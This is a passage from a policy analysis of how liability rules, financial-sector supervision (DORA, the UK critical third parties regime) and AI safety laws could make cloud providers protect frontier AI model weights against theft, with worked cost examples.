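In the first arrangement, the US government can still order the provider to retrieve the weights from the European site, or demand them directly from the developer. The host country also gains power over the building. If the two governments' laws conflict, the provider may have to break one country's law.

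Mistral is a French company whose models are available on American clouds. It has published the weights of many of them, so an order to hand over weights matters only for the models it keeps private. An American warrant could reach a private model on Amazon's machines even if those machines were in Paris. Amazon could raise the conflict with French law, but it couldn't use the CLOUD Act's special objection, because France has no agreement under the Act. Holding its own encryption keys would protect Mistral better than choosing a European region. Using a European host would also help, unless that host did enough business in the United States to be subject to American warrants.

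An American developer that rents from a foreign company faces the opposite problem. The US government can still order the developer to produce its weights, so it has little need to get them from the host. But the host answers first to its own government, which might want the model for reasons unrelated to crime. Agreements between governments can reduce this danger. Chavez describes an American partnership with the United Arab Emirates that includes security standards, audits and joint oversight, mostly to stop American technology from being diverted. Those terms give the developer an ally if something goes wrong, but they don't physically prevent the Emirati authorities from entering a building in Abu Dhabi.

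### Sovereign clouds and European ownership

European officials want to depend less on Washington's decisions. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The Act would sort services into four levels of assurance, from infrastructure located in the European Union up to a complete supply chain free of interference by other countries, and public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen named the CLOUD Act as a reason American providers would struggle to reach the strictest levels. She also wanted to make sure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Losing access to a service is a different danger from a provider being forced to hand over data, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models did only the former.

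The large providers have responded with "sovereign" clouds, which Chavez describes:

- Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate governance from its other regions, and EU residents operate it. Amazon plans to move gradually to EU citizens only.
- Microsoft promises European oversight, encryption with keys the customer holds, and a legal challenge to any order to suspend its European operations. It has also committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service.
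- Google offers extra controls on its own cloud, clouds that local partners run, and a version that can be cut off from outside networks entirely.

Providers and their defenders think the fear of the CLOUD Act is exaggerated. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, by the law firm CMS, argues that legal limits and technical safeguards make the risk smaller than critics suggest. AWS notes that the Act also applies to European providers with operations in the United States, so European ownership doesn't fully protect against it. Chavez agrees that ownership rules have limited effect, but concludes that no American provider can guarantee that the US government will never reach its customers' data. Local staff and separate management may make it harder for a parent company to comply with an order, but a court can still require it to comply if it controls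 the data.

Critics and providers agree most about customer-held encryption keys, which protect stored weights no matter who owns the data center. Who owns it matters more when the model is running, because a government might try to make the provider help it obtain the weights.

Sovereign clouds mainly protect the customer's data, and they can make the developer's weights less safe. If a French ministry used an American model in a cloud run by a local partner, that partner would hold a complete copy of the weights. The US government might find it harder to read the ministry's documents, but the developer would have to trust the partner's technicians, and the French authorities would have a local company they could order to hand over the weights. An enclave would help less than usual in a cloud with no outside connection, because it couldn't contact the developer's key service and the developer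 would have to leave the means of decrypting its weights on site.

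## Moving legal liability onto software and cloud vendors in the United States

Governments can also protect weights by making providers legally liable for thefts they could have prevented. An American cloud provider currently owes its customers little beyond what its contract promises. Two official proposals, in 2020 and 2023, would have made software vendors pay for more of the harm their products allow. Congress enacted neither, and since 2025 the federal government has mostly moved away from vendor liability.

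### Who can prevent a theft most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution when it costs less than the harm it would prevent. If the cost falls on the victim instead, the victim has to pay that party to be careful, and the earlier examples show that such bargains often fail.

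The principle points to different companies in the five breach cases. In case A, the developer is the company that can most cheaply prevent the theft of its employee's login, by buying better login hardware and letting fewer people read the weights. Only the provider can repair its virtualization layer (case B) or guard its signing key (case D), and it hires the technician in case C. In case E, the chip supplier controls the factory where someone altered the firmware. The provider could inspect the parts it receives, but finding a hidden change in a finished part costs far more than preventing it.

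Often, though, both firms can take cheap precautions. In the total-effort example, putting the whole loss on either firm leaves the probability of theft at 0.70, because the other firm does nothing. Courts usually handle this with a negligence rule, under which the provider pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Suppose the law requires the provider to make the socially optimal effort of 0.3, and otherwise to pay the developer's whole loss of $10 billion. Meeting the standard costs the provider $4.5 billion. Falling short costs it at least $6.5 billion in expected damages and precautions, so it meets the standard. The developer recovers no damages from a provider that meets the standard, so it still chooses an effort of 0.1. The probability of theft falls to 0.40, compared with 0.60 under a perfect contract between the two firms. The total cost to society falls from $21.5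 billion to $17.0 billion. A legal standard can therefore reflect harm to outsiders even if no outsider sues.

The standard works only if the provider can't escape liability. If a contract caps that liability at $1 billion, falling short of the standard costs the provider about $0.7 billion, so it ignores the standard. If the firms discover only half of all thefts, falling short costs about $3.4 billion, which is still cheaper than complying. The legislature also has to know that 0.3 is the right number, which nobody currently knows.

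### When loss liability backfires

The best-known formal study of the question, *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011), casts doubt on whether vendors should pay for losses at all. It compares three rules. The first makes vendors compensate customers for losses from zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. The second makes vendors pay what customers spend on installing patches. The third makes vendors meet a security standard set by the government.

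In the model, customers decide whether to install each patch, and testing and installing it costs them money. Customers who don't install it make the network more dangerous for everyone else. The table gives the results when the vendor can also invest in making its software safer.

| Rule | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise both security spending and social welfare | Ineffective |
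| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
| Government standard | Can work better than either kind of liability | Works less well than sharing patching costs, unless patching is expensive |

If the vendor has no time to improve its software, loss liability doesn't raise welfare in either column. August explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* that a vendor facing claims tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the product, which limits what it might owe. The vendor can do this even when it also spends more on security.

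State attackers have zero-day attacks and would use them on a frontier model, so the right-hand column seems to apply to case B. But the liability model fits mass-market software better than AI hosting. The host itself patches the layers beneath the developer's software, so the developer can't endanger other tenants by neglecting those patches. The price effect could also be useful here, although August counts the lost use against the policy. A host that had to pay for stolen weights might refuse to keep them in a poorly guarded building, and fewer copies would make everyone else safer.

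The finding about standards applies better here. Microsoft lost control of a signing key it should have retired two years earlier, and a rule requiring providers to replace such keys on schedule wouldn't depend on predicting new kinds of attack.

### Why software vendors rarely pay now

American courts let people sue over injuries caused by faulty code, as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. But vendors face essentially no liability for purely financial harm, according to *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025). The main obstacle to suing over such losses is the economic loss rule, under which a company has no general duty to avoid carelessly costing others money.

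Courts give two reasons for the rule. It keeps one mistake from producing unlimited claims by strangers, and it makes companies that have a contract divide the risk there instead of asking a court to do so later. States apply the rule differently. A federal court handling the Target data breach examined it in eleven states and found that in six it didn't bar the claims at the outset. But vendors also disclaim liability in their contracts, and courts routinely enforce those terms, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate.

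In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan the national response to cyber threats, proposed a federal exception that would make companies that assemble software, hardware or firmware liable for attacks through a flaw they knew about and hadn't patched within 90 days. A victim could claim financial losses above $75,000, up to 15% of the company's annual revenue. A host whose only revenue was the $15 billion a year in the SpaceX example would owe up to $2.25 billion.

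That cap seems to apply to each lawsuit separately, so a vendor's total liability could exceed it. Musser calculated that if 425 of SolarWinds' largest customers had each sued over the 2020 attack on its software, together they could have claimed 6,375% of its annual revenue. The risk of many separate claims matters less for stolen model weights, where the main claimant would be one developer.

### The 2023 strategy and what became of it

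In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law making vendors liable for insecure software products and services. The law would stop vendors with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract, and would set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. It would also include a safe harbour that protected companies from lawsuits if they could show they had developed and maintained their software securely.

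Congress never passed such a law. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, promises in a single sentence to "address liability" and reduce compliance burdens. The phrase is ambiguous, but the context suggests relief for companies more than new claims against them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) read the strategy as a departure from the 2023 plan to shift liability to software developers. Cybersecurity Dive noted that less regulation had been businesses' biggest cybersecurity request to the administration.

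### Attestations for federal suppliers

The Biden administration had more success setting a condition for software used by federal agencies, which needed no new law. An executive order of May 2021 led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, to require the companies that made this software to sign a form attesting that they followed certain secure development practices. Musser notes that a false attestation could expose a company to penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

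In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to write stricter attestation requirements into the government's purchasing rules. President Trump's order of June 2025 removed that instruction but kept the work on updating the technical framework behind the form. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the attestation requirement itself. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and criticized it for neglecting insecure hardware.

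Part of the industry disagreed about the burden. Writing for SAFECode, an association of software companies, Lipner said in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group hadn't found the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's framework. Lipner argued that any company with a mature security programme would meet the framework and produce the evidence anyway.

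OMB still requires each agency to keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and to set assurance rules that match its risks. An agency may keep using the form and may also require a software bill of materials. OMB advises agencies that buy a cloud platform to ask for one that covers the system running in production. It also points agencies to a federal template for listing hardware components.

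A frontier developer could copy those two requests into its hosting contract. They would give it some of the inventory of server parts that CoSAI's framework leaves out. That inventory might help a little in case E, but an altered part would probably appear in it under its ordinary name.

The change also makes a future safe harbour from lawsuits harder to create. The Record described a government attestation as one way for a company to qualify for that protection, but each agency can now set its own requirements, so there is no single form that every federal supplier must sign.

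### Identity checks for cloud customers

In case B, the attacker begins by renting a virtual machine, so a provider that checked its customers' identities might turn the attacker away. President Trump ordered a rule requiring such checks in January 2021. Three years later, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

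Many providers objected. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized businesses, opposed the rule in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). The think tank ITIF argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks might not stop attackers like Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that entered American infrastructure through valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. ITIF also worried that the paperwork would draw staff away from finding real attacks.

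Comments closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* lists no later step. The objection about state attackers seems right for case B. An intelligence service can set up a company with genuine documents, so checks would mostly slow the attack and leave a better trail for investigators.

A different rule now requires some data centres to know who their customers are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which is far more than the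 one small machine an attacker in case B needs.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which issued the rule, said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting. The rule does not protect the weights already in those buildings. It also formally deleted a separate export classification for AI model weights, which a January 2025 rule had created and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

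| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal law making vendors liable for insecure software or clouds | None |
| Security attestation by federal software suppliers | Each agency decides |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, with no final rule |
| Licences for chips in data centres serving Chinese companies | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |
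| Separate export classification for model weights | Deleted |

Federal agencies can still act against poor security. The Federal Trade Commission's settlements have required a fairly consistent set of minimum security practices, but Musser describes this enforcement as sporadic and notes that it doesn't compensate victims. When the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a court let it pursue claims that the company had made misleading statements about its security, but rejected its argument that existing law required any particular level of security.

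### The case for liability, and what industry says against it

Advocates of vendor liability want the people who set security budgets to bear the cost of security failures. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier argued that chief executives will fix security problems once those problems affect their balance sheets. He wanted vendors to share the cost with the attacker, whoever wrote the attack tool and the network's owner, who at present bears all of it. Lawfare's *Bad Code* adds that ordinary users know too little about security to make vendors compete on it. A frontier AI developer knows a great deal about security but has a similar problem, because it can't see inside its cloud provider's data centers.

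Business groups have long doubted that lawsuits improve products. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004) thought it was unclear whether they do, and also denied that software developers were free of liability. Evidence from medicine is mixed. Musser cites research on laws that cap malpractice damages, including a study that found patients in Texas became less safe after the state adopted a cap, which suggests that liability affects care. Other studies found that caps stabilized the insurance market or brought more doctors to rural areas.

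A more practical worry is how much security to require. Jim Dempsey, a Stanford scholar quoted by The Record, acknowledged disagreement over "how to define a reasonably secure software product". He proposed a floor of specific rules against common flaws that attackers routinely exploit, along with a safe harbour that would protect vendors from other claims if they followed a sound development process (Livesay, 2024, *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*).

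Musser prefers to treat software developers like doctors or lawyers. A court would hear experts testify about what competent professionals normally do, and in exceptional cases a jury could find that the whole profession was careless. The hosting profession is small, which makes comparisons like the Cyber Safety Review Board's easier. But possibly no provider has adequate protection against a recruited technician, in which case customary practice would be too low a standard.

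Small vendors could suffer most from open-ended claims, since one flaw exists in every copy of a product and all the customers can sue at once. Reform proposals usually address this by capping liability and exempting people who give their code away. Musser cites a survey of 123 articles on software liability, none of which supported holding those developers liable. Companies that sign hosting contracts worth billions are too large for small size to be a serious objection to liability, but the heavy debts of some young hosts are a serious one.

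Vendors also object that no company can reliably stop a foreign intelligence service. Musser's example is Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company that almost certainly couldn't have stopped Russian hackers from using its accounting software to spread NotPetya. Most proposals cover only flaws that an attacker exploits, so they would still expose a company like Linkos to claims but spare CrowdStrike, whose untested update caused similar damage.

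A negligence rule answers much of this objection, because a company that took proper care would not be liable even if an attack succeeded. A state-linked group stole officials' email in 2023, and the Board still found the theft preventable. A host would also struggle to argue that an attack on frontier weights was unforeseeable, since developers publish reports predicting one. The objection still applies to a rule that made hosts pay for every theft, which would turn them into insurers.

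Liability can also make companies secretive, and it weakens their reason to look for thefts, just as payments under a contract do. The Solarium draft has a similar weakness. Its 90-day clock starts when the company learns of a flaw, so a company that doesn't look never starts it. Dempsey wanted vendors to be liable for some flaws they hadn't discovered but should have avoided, which would reduce the benefit of not looking. A legislature could also limit the safe harbour to companies that report suspected thefts promptly.

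Musser warns that a vendor nearing the 90-day deadline would rush out a patch that might break its customers' systems, even if the flaw was unlikely to be exploited. On a cloud's virtualization layer, such a patch could disrupt thousands of businesses. Musser sees this as a conflict between national security and consumers' interests. Some disruption may be worth accepting when the machine holds frontier model weights, but under a fixed deadline the provider can't weigh that disruption against the security risk.

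### Whether a developer could recover from its host

An AI developer that sued its cloud provider would have to show that the new law covered that kind of failure and that the law overrode their contract. The table compares the Solarium draft with Musser's proposal, which would let customers sue software developers for professional malpractice.

| Case | Solarium draft | Malpractice claim |
|---|---|---|
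| A: stolen employee login | No | Only if the provider designed its login system carelessly |
| B: flaw in the virtualization layer | Only if the provider left a known flaw unpatched for 90 days | Yes, if the provider was careless |
| C: recruited technician | No | No, because vetting staff isn't software work |
| D: forged logins | Perhaps, if a known software flaw helped the thief | Probably |
| E: altered firmware | Unlikely, because a secret change isn't a known flaw | Not against the chip supplier |

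Neither proposal covers case C, where the provider could plainly prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because both deal with faulty code and a frontier developer also depends on its host for guards, locks and honest staff. In case E, the malpractice claim fails because Musser would let only customers with a direct contract, and a few others close to them, sue. As AWS's supplier on Bedrock, Anthropic might not qualify either.

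The 2023 strategy would have stopped powerful vendors from "fully" disclaiming liability by contract, but a provider that caps its liability at a year's fees could argue that it hadn't done so. Alston & Bird (2023), a law firm, thought the strategy mainly targeted large technology companies and makers of consumer software. The strategy was meant to protect consumers and smaller businesses that had to accept a vendor's terms. Anthropic negotiates contracts worth more than $100 billion, so it would have a weak case for that protection.

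Musser's argument applies slightly better to a large developer. Courts distrust contracts that excuse professional malpractice, because the client usually can't judge the professional's work. Even a large developer like Anthropic can't judge how well Amazon maintains its virtualization layer. But it could have bargained for inspections, and a judge might well hold it to the terms it signed. None of the American proposals would clearly let a frontier developer recover more than its contract allows.

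Protecting outsiders would be a better reason for Congress to override negotiated liability caps than fairness to the developer, because two large companies can agree on a cap that suits them both but leaves the public exposed. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) observes that improving security and compensating victims often call for different rules. Improving security matters more for model weights, because no payment can bring them back once they are stolen. A government penalty would give the provider the same incentive as damages, and a regulator could impose one for weak security before any theft.

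### Whom the European directive compensates

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making software companies liable, but mostly for a different group of victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including software used over a network, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that the company was careless. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

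Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes at all. A developer whose weights leaked from a data centre in Dublin would get nothing, because it is a company and because copying a file neither destroys nor corrupts it.

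Someone injured by a weapon that a thief built with the stolen model might have a claim under the directive. A criminal's involvement doesn't by itself reduce a manufacturer's liability, and a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses an order to disclose evidence. The victim would still have to connect the injury to a defect in the developer's or the provider's software, and a technician who copies the weights by hand may not need to exploit a defect.

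## Supervising cloud providers directly, as financial regulators do

Liability makes a provider pay after a theft, if someone notices the theft and can prove who was careless. A supervisor can inspect the provider and demand changes before a theft happens. Several governments already supervise cloud providers this way on behalf of banks.

Banks have much the same problem as AI developers. A bank that keeps its accounts on Amazon's machines must still satisfy its regulator that the accounts are secure, but it can't search Amazon's buildings or punish Amazon for carelessness. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that US banks felt they had more trouble than foreign ones in getting audit rights from cloud providers. Banks also gain little by threatening to leave. The U.S. Treasury's 2023 *Treasury Cloud Report* found that moving complex work to another provider would take months or years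 in almost all cases.

A regulator can act for all the banks at once. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, regulators directly supervise a supplier if enough financial firms depend on it, and such a supplier is called a critical third party. The United States has an older system that works differently.

### The American power to examine a bank's suppliers

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal agencies can regulate and examine certain work that a bank outsources as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* also requires the bank to tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

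The Act lets examiners look at how a provider such as AWS processes a bank's data, but gives them no authority over the company in general or over its work for other kinds of customer. According to the U.S. Treasury, the agencies choose what to examine based on how critical a service is, how many institutions use it and how risky it is. Client banks can see part of the resulting report. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia that April, accompanied by an Amazon employee.

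Since 2022, a supplier covered by the Act has also had to warn affected banks about any computer-security incident that materially disrupts its services for four hours or more, or is likely to. A thief who copies files without disrupting those services would not trigger the rule.

Regulators are still unsure whether these powers are enough. The U.S. Treasury (2023) set out to determine whether these powers account for risks to the whole financial system. The OCC (2025), which regulates national banks, counted cloud storage and artificial intelligence among banks' essential outside services and worried about consolidation among the suppliers. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) says the OCC was also considering showing parts of its examination reports to more banks. In September, regulators complained that the companies running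 banks' main account systems sometimes tell banks very little (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

None of this relieves the bank of responsibility. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that under guidance proposed the same month, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. A trade group, CBA (2026), has urged regulators to use the 1962 Act to deal with suppliers directly, which suggests regulators do this less than some banks would like.

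### Europe's nineteen critical providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It lets regulators supervise the provider itself. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities first collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. They then applied four criteria from the regulation:

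- how badly the provider's failure would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are
- how far those firms use it for critical functions
- how hard it would be to replace

On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, alongside data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial suppliers. Each company has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

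The lead overseer can demand documents, carry out investigations and inspections, and recommend changes. It can also impose a daily penalty until the provider complies. The regulation caps this penalty at 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A provider with a turnover of $100 billion a year would owe up to about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months.

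However, the penalty applies only to a provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection. A provider that ignores a recommendation risks being named publicly instead. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the provider temporarily, but they would hesitate if banks needed months or years to replace it.

DORA also gives Europe less control over American companies than the list might suggest. An overseer can inspect a building outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

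### Britain's first four

The British regime began with a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's financial policy committee that reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability (quoted in HM Treasury, *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties*, 2024). Parliament created the necessary powers in 2023. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, and three financial regulators oversee them. The first four are subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and their supervision began on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Lewis Silkin expects more designations (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

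Companies designated under the UK's critical third parties regime must obey six fundamental rules and a set of more detailed ones, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, from Compare the Cloud, lists what regulators can require, including tests against set scenarios, staged incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts. The FCA, one of the three regulators, stresses that banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

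| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom regulators supervise | Suppliers, but only for their contracted banking work | 19 designated companies | Four designated companies |
| What they can order | Examination and regulation of that work | Documents and inspections, with changes only recommended | Compliance with rules, tests, reports and expert reviews |
| Does the bank keep its own duty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

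### The AWS outage and the first findings

On 20 October 2025, a software fault left an important AWS database service in Northern Virginia without a working network address. Services around the world, including those of several British banks, failed for much of the day. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government why it had not yet designated AWS as a critical third party. In January 2026, the committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

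Britain began supervising AWS almost nine months after the outage. The European list came out within a month, but the authorities had already planned it. The outage therefore seems to have added to the pressure for supervision in Britain, though it can't show what either regime would have prevented. The fault happened even though American regulators could already examine AWS's work for banks. That isn't strong evidence against examinations, since outsiders don't know which other faults they prevented.

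The findings published since then mostly describe the problem. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under DORA, which attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported in December 2026, a year after designation, that authorities were facing calls to act on poor patching by large technology companies. No overseer under DORA or the British regime is known to have fined a cloud provider or published findings about a named one.

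### Why these regimes fit model weights badly

Financial regulators mainly want services to keep running. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reported that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks began with suppliers, and that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major incidents. Given that record, regulators will reasonably spend more time on backups than on foreign agents. DORA does require overseers to assess data confidentiality and the physical security of data centres, so they could ask about guards and locks. But they would ask on behalf of banks, and a spy may want bank data much less than Claude's weights.

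Continuity and secrecy can even require opposite measures. Running Claude on several clouds protects a bank that relies on it from outages but makes Claude's weights easier to steal, so a regulator that cared only about continuity might push Anthropic to use several clouds.

*European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria for designation in future. There is no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, perhaps because supervision would make it easier to sell to banks. If Anthropic were designated, it would have to answer an overseer's questions, which could include how it checks its cloud providers. That would be useful even if the overseer's main purpose was to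 keep banks' services running.

The criteria for designation also fit poorly, because they are based on how many important firms depend on a supplier. Amazon meets them, but Theseus Infrastructure would not, because its data centres will serve only Anthropic. One of those data centres could hold a model that a foreign state wants more than it wants anything in an ordinary data centre. SpaceX and CoreWeave are on neither the European nor the British list.

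Financial supervision also starts with the bank. A bank needs a licence, and the largest American banks have government examiners permanently assigned to them. Regulators can learn about a supplier by asking the banks that use it, and can put pressure on it through those banks. But no American law requires a frontier AI developer to have a licence, and no regulator has a register of where a developer's model weights are.

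### Whether AI safety laws reach the host

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Because the duty falls on companies that train frontier models, it could apply to Google as the developer of Gemini, but not as the owner of a building where Claude's weights are stored. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also addresses developers.

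California came closer to regulating hosts in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training powerful models and to be able to shut down those customers' work, but it did not specify how operators should guard customers' model weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty falls on the developer even when it rents the data centre. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, also promise to report serious security breaches within five days of learning of them, including any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. However, a developer can't report a theft that its cloud provider hasn't disclosed to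 it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's commitment to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The commitment concerns people within the company that makes the model, so it doesn't divide responsibility between that company and its cloud provider. Enforcement has also started with developers. In August 2026 the Commission made its first demands for information under the AI Act, asking leading developers about cybersecurity among other things, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported.

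General cybersecurity laws place more duties on hosts. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires cloud providers and data-centre operators to manage security risks and give authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended similar duties to data centres above a certain size and required them to alert customers likely to be affected. Under such a duty, a host could have to warn a developer about an incident even if their contract doesn't require it.

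| Law | Duty on the developer | Duty on the host |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | None as a host |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report breaches | None as a host |
| NIS2 | Depends on what other services it offers | Manage security risks and report significant incidents |
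| UK bill, as introduced | Depends on what other services it offers | The same, and warn affected customers |

The last two laws set general standards for ordinary customers' data. They don't require a host to resist a state that is targeting a specific model.

### What direct oversight of AI hosting would need

A regulator would have to designate data centres according to what they hold, so that a new one with a single customer would count as much as one of Amazon's. The developer could report each site before loading a frontier model there. The regulator would need authority over both the developer and the cloud provider, including on resale platforms such as Bedrock.

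Regulators could write a security standard that uses RAND's five levels to name the attackers a site should stop. The standard would then have to turn that goal into duties and assign each one to a named company. A government could contribute most to vetting. A cloud provider can check a technician's criminal record, but only a government can check the name against what its intelligence services know.

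In the worked example, supervising both firms works better than supervising only the provider. If a regulator holds only the provider to the socially optimal effort, the probability of theft stays at 0.40, as under the negligence rule. Holding the developer to it as well would lower the probability to 0.20.

Penalties would have to be much larger than DORA's. Meeting the standard costs the provider $4.5 billion in the example. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a provider that did nothing, the fine would have to be at least $9 billion to make it comply. The regulator could instead order the weights removed from the site until the provider met the standard. At the original price of the SpaceX contract, that would cost the provider $1.25 billion a month, provided the contract let the developer stop paying. The developer would also lose computing capacity, so the regulator would face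 pressure never to use this power.

The regulator could run joint exercises that simulate attacks crossing the boundary between a developer and its cloud provider. Testers might forge a login with the provider's signing key, as in case D, and the regulator could time how long each company took to notice and to tell the other. DORA already allows several financial firms to test a shared supplier in one pooled exercise, and two developers with the same cloud provider could do the same.

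The developer and the cloud provider would each report suspected copying directly to the regulator, even if it disrupted no service and hurt nobody. A provider tempted to stay silent would know that the developer might report the same event. This works best when both companies can see signs of the theft. On Bedrock, where only AWS monitors the machines, the regulator would need access to AWS's records.

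| Case | What the regulator could require |
|---|---|
| A: stolen employee login | Stronger logins and fewer people with access at the developer; records at the provider that help trace the thief |
| B: flaw in the virtualization layer | Independent testing, and a confidential warning to other hosts |
| C: recruited technician | Government vetting, and unannounced inspections |
| D: forged logins | Regular replacement of signing keys at the provider; a separate login system for the developer's key service |
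| E: altered firmware | Inspection of deliveries, though a full answer needs authority over chip suppliers |

### Duplication, expertise and complacency

Cloud providers can fairly object that they already answer to many regulators. Amazon could face the same question about its guards from European and British financial authorities, American bank examiners and a new AI regulator. Governments can reduce this repetition by sharing results. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing these companies. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) described the agreement as a response to cyberattacks and web outages. The objection is much weaker for a new host that no financial regulator supervises.

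A regulator may also lack qualified inspectors. They would have to understand both AI hardware and foreign intelligence services, and the companies they inspected could pay them far more. The regulator would probably not need many of them. The earlier estimate for a developer that uses several clouds was 33 to 93 sites. If five inspectors spent two weeks at each site once a year, the work would occupy about 7 to 20 people full time.

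The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would suit this work better than bank examiners. It already inspects thousands of private sites where contractors handle classified work, and its rules cover staff vetting and insider threats. It would still need to learn how a frontier model runs.

Any regulator would become a target for attackers, because its files would show where model weights are stored and which sites are poorly secured. In April 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, disclosed that intruders had read its staff's emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about the banks it supervises. An AI regulator could leave detailed findings at the inspected site and keep only brief conclusions, though that would make it harder to compare cloud providers.

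Finally, a developer might put less effort into its own security once the government was inspecting its cloud provider. In the example, this depends on how the defences combine. Suppose the regulator holds the provider to an effort of 0.3 and the developer bears the whole private loss.

| How the defences combine | Developer's effort before | Developer's effort after | Probability of theft after |
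|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Best shot | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

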